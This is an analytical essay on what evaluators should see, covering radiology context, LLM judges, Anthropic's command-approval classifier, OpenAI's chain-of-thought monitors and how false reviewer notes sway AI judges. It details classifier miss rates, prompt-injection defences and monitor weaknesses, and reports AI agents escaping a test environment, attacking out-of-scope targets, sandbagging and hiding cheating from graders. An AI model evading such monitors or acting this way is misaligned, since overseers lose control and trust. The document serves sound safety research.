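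Two studies in that review suggest how clinical history helps. Rickett, Finlay and Jagger gave seven readers 50 X-rays of injured limbs with subtle fractures or dislocations. Readers got 72.3% right with a vague note such as "injured hand" and 80.3% right with the exact location of the symptoms. Berbaum and colleagues varied the timing of the history in a study of 64 X-rays of children. Nine readers scored 0.745 for accuracy when they got the history before looking at the image, 0.693 when they got it afterward and 0.675 without it. The last two figures don't differ significantly. The history seems to have helped mainly by directing the readers' search, because if they had used it only to adjust their opinion of what they saw, it should have helped almost as much afterward. In the track-record model, the history reduced V, the noise in the reader's own impression.

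Information that helps reviewers know where to look can also mislead them. Babcook, Norman and Coblentz gave four readers ambiguous chest X-rays of children, some of whom had bronchiolitis, a lung infection. When a normal X-ray came with a history that suggested the infection, readers found significantly more signs of it. Castillo and colleagues gave this study only three points out of nine for quality. Leslie, Jones and Goddard compared reports on 50 CT scans before and after the readers saw the doctor's request. The request contained wrong information in five cases, and three of those reports became less accurate.

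Even the overall gain from context may be smaller than it looks. *New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy* (2006) points out that the doctor who receives the report usually has the earlier information as well. A radiologist who reads an ultrasound with the patient's earlier mammogram in view will tend to agree with the mammogram, and will often be right, but the doctor already has the mammogram. A fair comparison therefore measures the accuracy of the two tests combined, both when the radiologist saw the mammogram and when they didn't. In a study of women with breast symptoms, ultrasound readings were 4.6% more accurate with the mammogram in view, as measured by the area under the ROC curve (the chance that a reader rates a diseased case as more suspicious than a healthy one). The differences were much smaller when the two tests were combined.

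Less skilled readers probably also gain more from context. In *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging*, a small study of cancer scans, a resident gained more from clinical information than two experienced radiologists did. This is weak evidence because the study had only one resident, but it fits the model, in which background helps most when the evaluator can't get much from the work itself.

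### Judging an answer without knowing who asked

An LLM judge that compares chatbot answers often isn't told who asked the question or why. "Is coffee good for you?" has one good answer for most people and another for somebody with high blood pressure. A judge that sees only the question and two answers has to guess what the person needed, and it may simply choose the better-written answer.

In *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024), Malaviya, Chang and colleagues examined 3,580 questions from five language model benchmarks. About 76% were open-ended, 19% were subjective and 18% lacked essential information. For 1,881 questions that three models agreed needed more context, the researchers used language models to write follow-up questions with possible answers, such as "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes". They picked one answer to each follow-up question to give a consistent description of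 what the person wanted. They then compared three pairs of chatbots with this context shown to nobody, to the judges only, or to both the judges and the chatbots. Five LLM judges assessed each pair of answers, and three people also assessed the answers to 100 questions per pair of chatbots.

The table shows the percentage of comparisons that each model in the pair won. The rest were ties.

| Pair | Judges | No context | Context for judges only | Context for both |
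|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / Gemini 1.5 Flash | LLM | 39 / 53 | 54 / 46 | 68 / 32 |
| | Human | 40 / 49 | 41 / 51 | 53 / 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet / Llama 3.1 405B | LLM | 47 / 47 | 45 / 55 | 75 / 24 |
| | Human | 59 / 38 | 46 / 36 | 56 / 24 |
| Gemma 2 27B / Jamba 1.5 Large | LLM | 55 / 39 | 47 / 53 | 64 / 36 |
| | Human | 39 / 54 | 37 / 50 | 49 / 34 |

Malaviya and colleagues conclude that context can reverse which model wins. The middle column supports this for LLM judges. The chatbots had written their answers without context, and telling the judges about the user reversed two of the rankings and turned a near tie into a win for Llama. Human judges didn't reverse any ranking until the chatbots had the context too, which meant the answers were also different.

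Context also raised agreement among the LLM judges by 8 to 11 percentage points when only the judges had it. Agreement among human judges rose by 3 to 5 points, which wasn't statistically significant. When justifying their choices, judges with context cited style, length or tone 5 to 7 points less often and the content of the answer more often.

More agreement doesn't necessarily mean better judgment. Up to ten follow-up questions amount to a checklist, and judges who use the same checklist will tend to agree even if it is a bad one. The human judges in the context conditions had to check every item before giving their overall preference, which may have made them pay attention to content whatever the items were. LLM and human judges preferred the same model in only one of the three pairs when only the judges had the context, and in all three when the chatbots had it too.

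That last result suggests giving the proposer and the evaluator the same account of what the user needs. A judge that knows about the user's high blood pressure will mark down an answer whose author was never told of it. That may be right for judging whether the answer suits this user, but unfair for judging which chatbot is better. Similarly, a reviewer of agent actions might approve deleting `fax_number` as routine cleanup if its input omits the user's message telling the agent that hospitals still send their orders by fax.

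Leaving out the context doesn't make a judge neutral about users, either. Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how well GPT-4o's answers, written without context, would suit different kinds of people. The answers seemed to suit Western, better-off, and young or middle-aged users best. Human ratings correlated only weakly to moderately with the model's, from 0.28 for income to 0.65 for age, so the pattern is tentative. The users were also invented. All the models date from 2024, and later judges may respond to context more or less strongly.

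## Showing an evaluator the proposer's reasoning

A proposer's reasoning differs from the fact that the user had high blood pressure, which neither chatbot wrote, because the proposer chooses every word of its reasoning and may want the evaluator to agree. Anthropic hides explanations like the one about the fax column from the classifier that approves commands in Claude Code. OpenAI shows the private reasoning of its most capable models to the systems that monitor them for misbehavior. Both policies can make sense because the evaluators have different jobs.

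### What Claude Code's classifier reads

When Anthropic designed this classifier, Claude Code by default asked the user before it ran a command or modified a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic worried that many had stopped reading them closely. In *auto mode*, which became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026, an AI classifier decides instead of the user. Most actions never reach the classifier. The agent may freely read and search files and edit files inside the project, where the user can review the changes later. The classifier, which runs on Anthropic's model Sonnet 4.6, checks shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere.

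The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands (its *tool calls*), but not the agent's prose or the commands' results. Software also strips out the descriptions the agent attaches to its commands. In the fax example, the classifier would see the request to clear out unused fields and the deletion command. If the agent had first searched the code for `fax_number`, the classifier would see the search but not what it found.

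The classifier also gets a prompt that Anthropic wrote and users can partly adapt. The prompt lists more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as destroying data, weakening security or changing shared resources that the agent didn't create, along with a few exceptions. The classifier is supposed to judge a command by its real effect and then decide whether the user authorized it, and an action doesn't count as authorized just because it serves the user's goal.

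The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it outputs a single token, yes or no, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". If the output is no, the command runs. If it is yes, the same model reads the same input again with a different final instruction, to reason carefully before deciding. Careful reasoning is therefore used only on the minority of actions that look suspicious at first. A blocked agent gets the reason for the refusal and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it has to stop and ask a human.

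Anthropic's first reason for withholding the agent's prose is that it could persuade the classifier to approve a dangerous action. An agent can do this sincerely, for instance by calling a file "definitely agent-owned" when it is mistaken about who owns it. In January 2026, researchers reported that changing only an agent's reasoning text could inflate its approval from AI judges.

Anthropic's second reason is that the results of commands may contain instructions planted by an attacker. It argues that the classifier rarely needs these results. If a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to some website and the agent tries to, the classifier can refuse without reading the file, because the user never asked for this. The agent still reads such files, so a separate program scans them first and adds a warning if the content looks like an attempt to hijack the agent.

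Removing the agent's prose gets harder when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent receives its instructions where a user's message would normally be, so they would all look authorized. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the first agent delegates the task, while the classifier can still compare it with what the user asked for. When the second agent reports back, Anthropic runs the classifier again on that agent's whole history of actions.

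### Testing what to include

Anthropic also tried adding the agent's messages and the tool results to the classifier's input, but performance fell on its test set of *overeager* actions, in which an agent trying to help had gone beyond what the user allowed. When Anthropic gave the classifier only the tool calls, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

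The drop from adding information means the classifier used the additions badly, since an ideal evaluator could have ignored them. Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the verdict. A better reader might cope with the full transcript if length was the problem, but might still be swayed if framing was. The test can't separate these two explanations, because Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool results together and published no figures for the comparison.

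The result for tool calls alone is easier to interpret. A classifier that can't see the user's messages can't tell whether the user authorized a destructive command, so it is more likely to block one. It would catch more unwanted deletions, but it would also block the deletion of `fax_number` after a user had asked for it.

### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic tested the chosen version on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees, 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterward, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data somewhere it shouldn't go.

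| | Harmless real actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage would have stopped. In 10,000 harmless calls, it cuts wrong blocks from 850 to 40. Among the 52 overeager actions, it raises misses from three or four to about nine.

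With nine misses out of 52, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate is roughly 9% to 30%. This range holds only if the 52 actions are typical, and they include only overeager actions that somebody noticed. Anthropic also used them to tune the first stage, which could make the results look better than they would on new cases.

Harmless actions are so much more common than dangerous ones that most blocks could be mistakes even if the evaluator blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions. Anthropic can tolerate this because a wrong block usually makes the agent try once more rather than ending the session.

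In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. In one case, a user had said "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier took this to cover a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Showing the classifier the agent's reasoning would probably not have helped in these cases, because the agent had presumably read the user's words just as generously and would have argued for that reading.

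Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives newer figures. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of them. The classifier stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped six that the classifier had allowed. Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests refused about 5% of the dangerous commands.

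These results are good evidence that tired people make poor approvers, but they don't show that the classifier has improved since the test on 52 actions. The 11% miss rate on clearly dangerous commands can't be compared with the 17% on actions that a user might have appeared to authorize. The August post doesn't update the 0.4% and 17% figures. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a careless approval.

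Anthropic's data from real use point the same way but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

### Facts the classifier can't see

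Anthropic accepts that a classifier without tool outputs can't tell a looked-up identifier, such as "job abc123", from an invented one. In a related incident from the company's log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a computing cluster, chose the one with the closest name and tried to delete it. A classifier that sees only the user's message and the command couldn't tell whether the agent had found the user's only job, guessed among several similar names, or invented the identifier.

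Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the classifier might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous or if it had too little information about the user's environment. Anthropic later addressed the second weakness without showing the classifier anything the agent had written. In a two-week trial, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against these attacks mainly by giving it more information about what it was protecting. For example, the classifier now receives information about whether code is being uploaded to a public or private destination, and about the current state of the project's files before a command that could discard unsaved work.

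After these changes, the classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Apollo had kept secret from Anthropic, it caught about half of those it had missed before, but missed about 2% of those it had caught. The attacks were artificial and deliberately difficult, so 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

The new inputs differ from the agent's prose in their source. An agent might write "there is no unsaved work here", and a program that checks the files might report the same thing, but only the program's report is independent of the agent's goal of proceeding. For the fax column, a program could list every view and piece of code that mentions `fax_number` and attach the list to the command. The classifier would then have the evidence that the agent's sentence about March supposedly summarized.

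### What private reasoning can reveal

Facts about the environment help an evaluator establish what an action will do, but they reveal little about why the agent chose it. In an example from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), a model writes in its chain of thought that it wants full control of the user's computer and will lie to get it. A request for such access might seem routine, since many installation programs need it, but an evaluator who has read the reasoning knows that this one is not routine.

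OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how reliably monitors (people or other models watching for misbehavior) can detect mistakes or unsafe behavior from a model's reasoning and actions. A separate property, *faithfulness*, is whether the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. Reasoning can leave out most of what influenced an answer and still mention the plan that a monitor needs to know about.

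A chain of thought is also less likely than a rationale to be written to persuade, because the model isn't addressing it to a reviewer. This advantage depends on how the model was trained and whether it expects its reasoning to be read. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, calls the chain of thought a "fragile" opportunity for AI safety and asks whether it would become less informative if models knew it was monitored.

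OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released on 3 September 2026, compares monitors with and without access to the model's reasoning. After Astra performed a task, another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered a question about what Astra had done. One version of this monitor saw the task and Astra's chain of thought. Another saw the task, Astra's actions and their results, and its final answer. A third saw all of these.

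Some questions asked whether a hint in the task had influenced Astra's answer. Others asked which steps Astra had taken on a problem with only a few possible solutions, or whether its work involved a certain behavior, such as cheating on a coding test. OpenAI scored the monitors by multiplying the share of positive cases they flagged by the share of negative cases they didn't flag. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25.

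Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions, and their scores generally rose as the reasoning got longer. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found the same advantage in two much smaller open models. These models run their input through the same layers several times, so they can do more computation without writing more text. On one task, an action-only monitor's score for the smaller model fell from 93% to 32% as the passes rose from four to eight. For the larger model, it stayed above 95%, so how much actions reveal varies a lot between models.

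OpenAI concludes that many highly destructive actions are incriminating in themselves, so a monitor could flag them without reading the model's reasoning. *Sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test or on safety research, is harder to detect. The poor result looks the same whether the model was holding back or couldn't do any better, and its reasoning may be the only evidence that it was holding back.

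Seeing a model's reasoning can help an evaluator tell a knowing violation from an oversight, as in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that the system card summarizes. AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulated environment, and Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the task's scope. In a subset of runs chosen because they were likely to lead to this behavior, Astra considered the scope in its chain of thought every time, but often attacked out-of-scope targets anyway. It also considered whether the environment was simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how far this explains its behavior. A monitor that saw only the actions would not have known that Astra considered either question.

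OpenAI also replayed the records of a real incident from July, in which its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the company's expanded monitoring system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. The system includes reviewer models that read reasoning and tool use, and programs that look for patterns in a model's internal activity, so the replay doesn't show how much the reasoning contributed. OpenAI had also built the system after learning what happened in July, so a new kind of incident might be harder to detect.

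### When the reasoning becomes less informative

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the day Astra was released, states that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought and better able to control what it writes there. An earlier OpenAI article, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, had treated the lack of such control as a safeguard.

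According to the system card, most of the decline came from shorter reasoning. Astra often left out or weakened the evidence that a monitor needed, and it produced empty or nearly empty chains of thought more often than Sol. When OpenAI compared long chains of thought of similar length, the difference largely disappeared in several tests but persisted in two. One of these, "Patient Opinion", used health questions with an added hint. The hint changed the pattern of Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Similarly, the AI referees in the affiliation studies favored prestigious universities in their ratings without saying so in their reviews.

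In the same test, Astra's final answers acknowledged the hint more often than Sol's did, so a monitor that read only the answers did better with Astra. A monitor that read only the reasoning did worse with Astra. Averaged over all the tests, Astra scored higher than Sol with action-only monitors and lower with monitors that read the reasoning, including those that saw everything. OpenAI attributes some of the action-only gains to errors the monitor made about Sol, so not all of those gains mean that Astra was more open.

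This decline makes it harder to interpret the evidence that Astra behaves better. OpenAI simulated both models on 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees, and a monitor flagged serious misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But the monitor judged misbehavior from the chain of thought, so if Astra writes down less of what would count against it, some of the improvement may not be real. Tests that score actions also favor Astra, which suggests that much of the improvement is real. For example, when the models hit a barrier such as a denied-access error in a simulated workplace, Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

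OpenAI published these findings itself, but the cause is disputed. TNW (2026) describes reports, which OpenAI hadn't confirmed, that the company might have deliberately limited visibility into the model's outputs to make it more capable. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". In the system card, OpenAI writes that it is still investigating and that, without new ways to show that its models are aligned, it won't accept a further decline beyond a certain limit, which the card doesn't state.

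### Hiding reasoning from the graders used in training

OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't cause the change by grading Astra's chain of thought directly. Such grading is risky because it can teach a model to hide its cheating. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to produce whatever scored well. Suppose the model writes "I'll make the test pass without fixing the bug" and then does so. A grader that reads this may give it a low score. The model could then learn not to cheat, or it could learn to cheat without writing about it. In the second case, its chain of thought would become useless to any monitor that read it later.

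Withholding reasoning from a training grader therefore has a different purpose from withholding the agent's prose in Claude Code. The grader might well judge more accurately if it saw the reasoning, but developers hide it to preserve the reasoning as evidence for other evaluators. Showing it to the grader would change what reasoning the proposer records, whereas in Taylor and Yildirim's model of blind review, the evaluator's information changed how hard authors worked.

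A monitor can read the same reasoning without this side effect as long as its findings don't become part of the score. If developers automatically penalized every attempt that a monitor flagged, the monitor would in effect be a grader.

AI companies have accidentally let graders see a model's chain of thought during training. OpenAI built a system to detect this and found that it had happened in parts of the training of several models. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, assesses OpenAI's account in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. According to the review, Anthropic had made a similar mistake in 8% of the training episodes for its Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 models.

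OpenAI concluded that the accident had probably done little harm. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and a general measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training for one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on that measure. Redwood mostly agreed and judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing the models.

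A general measure would still miss changes in rare statements. In GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. Redwood imagines that in 0.1% of those, the model mentioned a dangerous goal and the grader marked it down. That would be 15 attempts in a million (the review gives a figure ten times as large, apparently by mistake). Training runs are so large that even this might teach the model to stop mentioning such goals, while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. Redwood estimates perhaps a 3% chance that something like this happened. If it did, Redwood says, the model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage, but developers would have lost an early sign that the model had bad goals.

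Training can still change a model's reasoning when graders don't see it. Redwood points out that training on a model's outputs can change its chain of thought, and that a new model trained on an older model's outputs may inherit the older model's habits. It thinks these effects may matter more than small amounts of accidental grading of the reasoning.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because OpenAI doesn't disclose the scale of its training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A list of what each grader could read would be a useful part of that documentation, since OpenAI found its own mistake only by scanning earlier runs.

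### Judging an action and judging an agent

The approval classifier and the misbehavior monitor have different tasks. The classifier decides whether an action is acceptable. To judge the deletion of the fax column, it needs the user's request, the exact command, the company's rules, and reliable facts about what still uses the column. It doesn't need the agent's motive, because deleting a column that the billing program reads causes the same damage whether the agent was careless or malicious. The agent's rationale is useful only for the claims it contains, and a program can often check those directly.

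A monitor has to determine what a system is trying to do, and it can't do that from the damage alone, since honest mistakes and deliberate harm can look identical. It needs the chain of thought, the actions and their results, preferably over many tasks, because one bad deletion is weak evidence. OpenAI's production monitor for Astra gets all three. Astra's reasoning now reveals less than it used to, which is a reason to add evidence from actions while still reading the chain of thought, since it sometimes contains the only sign of intent.

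The two evaluators also differ in how many false alarms they can tolerate. An approver that refuses too often stops the agent from working. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* points out that a monitor with a high false-positive rate can still be useful if the model can easily try again.

Anthropic considers the two kinds of check complementary. The classifier can block a forbidden action even if the model conceals its bad intentions, and a monitor can catch a harmful aim revealed in the model's reasoning even if its actions look harmless.

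A company that runs both has to decide how the monitor's findings should affect approval. Passing the monitor's summary to the classifier could bring back the agent's framing, now endorsed by another evaluator. It would be safer to let the monitor stop an action or call a human, but never approve an action. Reasoning that counts against the agent is more credible than reasoning in its favor, since an agent seeking approval has no reason to invent evidence against itself. The monitor should stop the deletion if the agent's chain of thought read "billing may still use this column, but nobody will notice", but if it read "no code has read this column since March", the classifier should still wait for search results.

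## Showing an evaluator earlier verdicts or the session that produced the work

A monitor's summary would give the approval classifier an earlier verdict. Conference organizers must also decide whether to show human reviewers earlier verdicts, because authors often revise a rejected paper and submit it to the next conference. *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) reports that in 2020 NeurIPS required authors to declare what they had changed since a rejection, and IJCAI, a general AI conference, made them place the earlier reviews in front of the paper. A reviewer can learn from old reviews which weaknesses to look for, but she also learns that somebody else turned the paper down.

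### Reviewers who learned of an earlier rejection

Stelmakh and colleagues tested how news of an earlier rejection, by itself, affects reviewers. They invited students and recent graduates, mostly from five leading US universities, to write a trial review, and promised the best of them a place among the reviewers for ICML 2020. Each person reviewed one of 19 unpublished machine-learning papers. The first page of every paper had a short checklist, which for about half the reviewers only covered whether the authors had submitted their code. For the rest, it also stated that NeurIPS had rejected the paper in 2019. The researchers chose at random who saw this second item, regardless of the paper's real history, and the participants didn't know that the checklist was part of an experiment. The analysis covers 133 reviews, 65 of them by people who had seen the rejection.

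Those 65 reviewers gave overall scores 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale (95% interval 0.24 to 1.30). On five-point scales, they scored the papers 0.46 lower for quality, 0.44 lower for clarity and 0.36 lower for significance. The drop of 0.21 for originality wasn't statistically significant. The drop for clarity is the most revealing, because a reader can judge clarity from the page and has little use for another conference's opinion of it. It suggests that the news affected how reviewers read the paper, as well as their guesses about flaws they couldn't check. These reviewers were no less confident in their scores than the other reviewers.

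A drop of 0.78 isn't necessarily too large. A real rejection is some evidence against a paper, though it is weak because reviewers of the same paper often disagree. The experiment shows that reviewers lowered their scores because of the rejection, but not whether they lowered them too much. The WSDM experiment left the same question open about authors' names. Whether or not the drop is justified, it could have a large effect on which papers are accepted. At ICML in 2012, papers with an average score of 2.67 on a four-point scale were six times as likely to be accepted as papers with 2.33. With three reviewers, one reviewer can make that difference by changing a score by one point.

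The participants were novices, and Stelmakh and colleagues warn against extending the result to senior reviewers. But ICML took on 52 of them as reviewers, and the conference's area chairs rated their reviews slightly better than those of other reviewers.

Experienced reviewers also move toward other people's verdicts. Stelmakh and colleagues describe an experiment by Teplitskiy and others in which medical school faculty scored grant applications and then saw scores that supposedly came from other anonymous reviewers. The researchers had generated these scores at random, some above the reviewer's own and some below. Afterward, 47% of the reviewers changed their score, and in all but one of about 185 cases they moved toward the invented score. Some may only have wanted to help the panel agree, as grant reviewers are usually expected to do.

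### A false note to a judge that can check

A conference reviewer can read a paper but usually can't rerun its experiments. An agentic judge can check the work itself, so it should need other opinions less. Brown and colleagues tested this with four judges: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the open models Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. Each judge received the full record of another AI agent's work, along with tools such as database queries, file access or web search, and had to decide whether the agent had completed its task. The tasks came from five collections, covering databases, file organization, web research, command-line work and repairs to real software. Each collection had an automatic check that supplied the right answer.

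Each judge first assessed every item three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then added a sentence to the judge's instructions and had it assess the item three more times. The researchers invented a domain expert who, according to this sentence, had already reviewed the record and determined "with confidence" that the agent had left some requirements unmet or had met them all. They always chose the version that contradicted the judge's own verdict.

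A *harmful flip* is an item that the judge got right without the note and wrong with it. The harmful flip rate is the number of harmful flips divided by the number of items the judge got right without the note. On the file tasks, for example, Opus got 107 of 129 items right without the note and 43 of those 107 wrong with it, a rate of 40%. A *helpful flip* is a change from a wrong verdict to a right one. The table pools the five collections.

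| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Right verdicts that became wrong | Wrong verdicts that became right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) |

Brown and colleagues report that the note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, which matches Opus's average when each collection counts equally. Rates for individual judges on individual collections range from 3% (Sonnet on software repairs) to 77% (Qwen on database tasks, 36 of 47 items).

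Opus, the most accurate judge, was also the easiest to sway. If somebody added the note only where it was false, Opus's accuracy would fall from 76.3% to 47.0% and Sonnet's from 74.7% to 66.8%, which would make Sonnet the best of the four judges and Opus the worst. Part of Sonnet's resistance may come from a bias toward work like its own, since the agent whose work the judges assessed on the command-line and software tasks was Sonnet 4.6.

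Brown and colleagues suggest that judges resist better when a decisive test can settle the question, as with software repairs. Their figures give this limited support. Opus reversed 37% of its correct verdicts on software repairs and 40% on the file tasks, but GPT-OSS reversed more on software repairs (36%) than on the file tasks (29%).

A false report of failure usually overturned a larger share of correct verdicts than a false report of success. On the database tasks, the false report of failure overturned 61% of correct passes, and the false report of success overturned 34% of correct fails. The false report of failure also overturned more on the file tasks (50% against 18%), web research (53% against 14%) and command-line work (28% against 5%), but less on software repairs (21% against 36%). If a reviewer of database changes behaved the same way, a mistaken warning would often block a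 harmless deletion. A mistaken reassurance would mislead the reviewer less often, but each time it did, the reviewer could approve a deletion that destroys data the company needs.

### The wording that moved the judge

Brown and colleagues then varied the note one feature at a time, using only Sonnet. They gave Sonnet 138 records of failed tasks and a list of seven or nine kinds of error, and asked which errors each record contained. The note named the errors on the list. The researchers took the errors that Sonnet had left unmarked without the note and calculated the percentage that it marked with the note.

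| Feature varied | Wording of the note | Additional errors marked |
|---|---|---|
| Claim or request | An expert's review found these errors | 65% |
| | An instruction to treat the record as having these errors | 46% |
| | An expert flagged these errors, and somebody should verify them | 22% |
| | An instruction to verify these errors | 24% |
| Source | Domain expert | 80% |
| | Reviewer | 69% |
| | No source named | 62% |
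| | Automated checker | 54% |
| | Earlier AI judge | 38% |
| Confidence | "Definitely" | 62% |
| | "Likely" | 41% |
| | "Appearing to" | 35% |
| | "Possibly" | 22% |

A claim that the errors were present affected Sonnet two to three times as much as a request to check for them. Whether the sentence was a statement or an instruction mattered less. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as filler text of the same length, so most of the effect came from the claim. The effects of different features aren't directly comparable, because the rest of the sentence differed too.

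Some of the additional marks may be correct, so these percentages aren't error rates. The records came from failed tasks, and nobody had an answer key listing the errors in each. Correct marks are especially plausible for the requests to verify, since a judge that looks for a named error may find it. The confidence figures are harder to explain this way, because "definitely" gives a judge no more to look for than "possibly" does.

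The position of the note also mattered. The same sentence closed 77% of the gap when it was in the judge's instructions, 66% when it came in a user message at the end of the record, and 43% when the researchers inserted it into the record under review as an extra turn by the AI agent. A company that pastes earlier reviews into its judge's standing instructions therefore puts them where they have the most influence.

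Even a tentative remark can change a verdict. Brown and colleagues repeated the pass-or-fail test with a hedged comment that began "I only skimmed this quickly" and suggested that the agent might not have finished. Averaged over all combinations of judge and collection, this comment overturned 11% of correct verdicts, compared with 31% for the confident expert. The reviewer of the fax column could receive a comment about as weak, such as "Looks fine to me", every day.

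### Deferring after a correct check

Most of these flips weren't due to laziness. Brown and colleagues had three language models compare each flipped assessment with the one the same judge gave the same item when not shown the note, and sort the flips into three types.

In *over-trust*, the judge investigates properly and reaches the right conclusion, but gives the opposite verdict because of the note. One judge was checking whether an agent had moved customer records into a new database. It confirmed that all 200 records had arrived with the required fields filled in correctly and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but failed the agent out of deference to the expert.

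In *hallucination*, the judge makes up a reason. One task required sorting nine files into folders by size. The judge confirmed that every file was in the right place, but then decided that the agent had worked in a backup folder that the real check wouldn't look at. The judge's own commands had shown that this was the folder under evaluation.

In *under-investigation*, the judge stops too early. In one case, an agent asked to analyze a company's employee records instead made up a table of 12 people and analyzed that. Without a note, the judge queried the real tables, found about 300,000 employees and rated the work 25% complete. When given a note that the work was complete, the judge saw the same list of tables but stopped after checking the 12 invented rows and rated the work 95% complete.

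Over-trust accounted for 75% of harmful flips by Opus and 67% of those by Sonnet, while the open models' failures were spread more evenly across the three types. One of the three models that sorted the flips was Opus 4.7 itself, so an independent check was important. Three people classified 97 of the flips without seeing the models' labels, and by majority they attributed 73% to over-trust, 18% to under-investigation and 9% to hallucination. The models overstated how often judges invent evidence, classifying 26 of the 97 flips as hallucination where the people found nine, but they were right that over-trust was the most common type.

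The Claude judges usually went wrong after finding the right answer, so telling them to investigate more would not address the problem. Their flip rate rose with the number of steps they took (a correlation of 0.21 for Opus and 0.23 for Sonnet), whereas it fell for GPT-OSS (−0.27) and Qwen (−0.12). A long log of checks is therefore no sign that a Claude judge will resist a false verdict. These correlations don't show that investigating makes a judge more likely to accept a false verdict, because nobody controlled the number of steps. A judge may take more steps because its findings conflict with the note, or because the task is hard and leaves more room for doubt.

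Some deference from the judge would be reasonable. It hadn't been told the note was false, and an expert might have noticed a requirement the judge had overlooked. By Bayes' law, a confident report from a reliable expert should lower the judge's confidence, sometimes enough to reverse the verdict. But this expert gave no reason, and in the database case the judge had already checked the requirements directly. The flips caused by someone who admitted to skimming are even harder to defend.

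### What the remedies lose

The helpful flips show what a judge would lose if nobody passed on earlier verdicts. Brown and colleagues found that the note had prompted a new and decisive check in 33% of them. In 38%, the judge had reconsidered evidence it already had, and in 29% it had deferred to the note, which happened to be right. In one case of a new check, an agent had claimed that a director's published list of favorites included a certain film. The website blocked automated visitors, so the judge without a note assumed the claim was true. With a note saying the agent had failed, the judge found an archived copy of the list and saw that the film wasn't on it.

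The researchers tried four remedies on Sonnet:

- a one-line warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable and that the judge should reach its own conclusion from the evidence
- a requirement to cite a specific observation for every criterion of the task
- a page of guidelines on judging from evidence, distilled from Sonnet's own past assessments
- a second pass, without tools, that overturned any failing verdict that didn't cite a specific failure

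The last column below is a calculation from their rates. It assumes 1,000 items, of which the judge would get 750 right without a note, roughly Sonnet's actual accuracy. (In this comparison, Sonnet's rates without a remedy were 18% and 30%, against 11% and 33% in the larger count above.)

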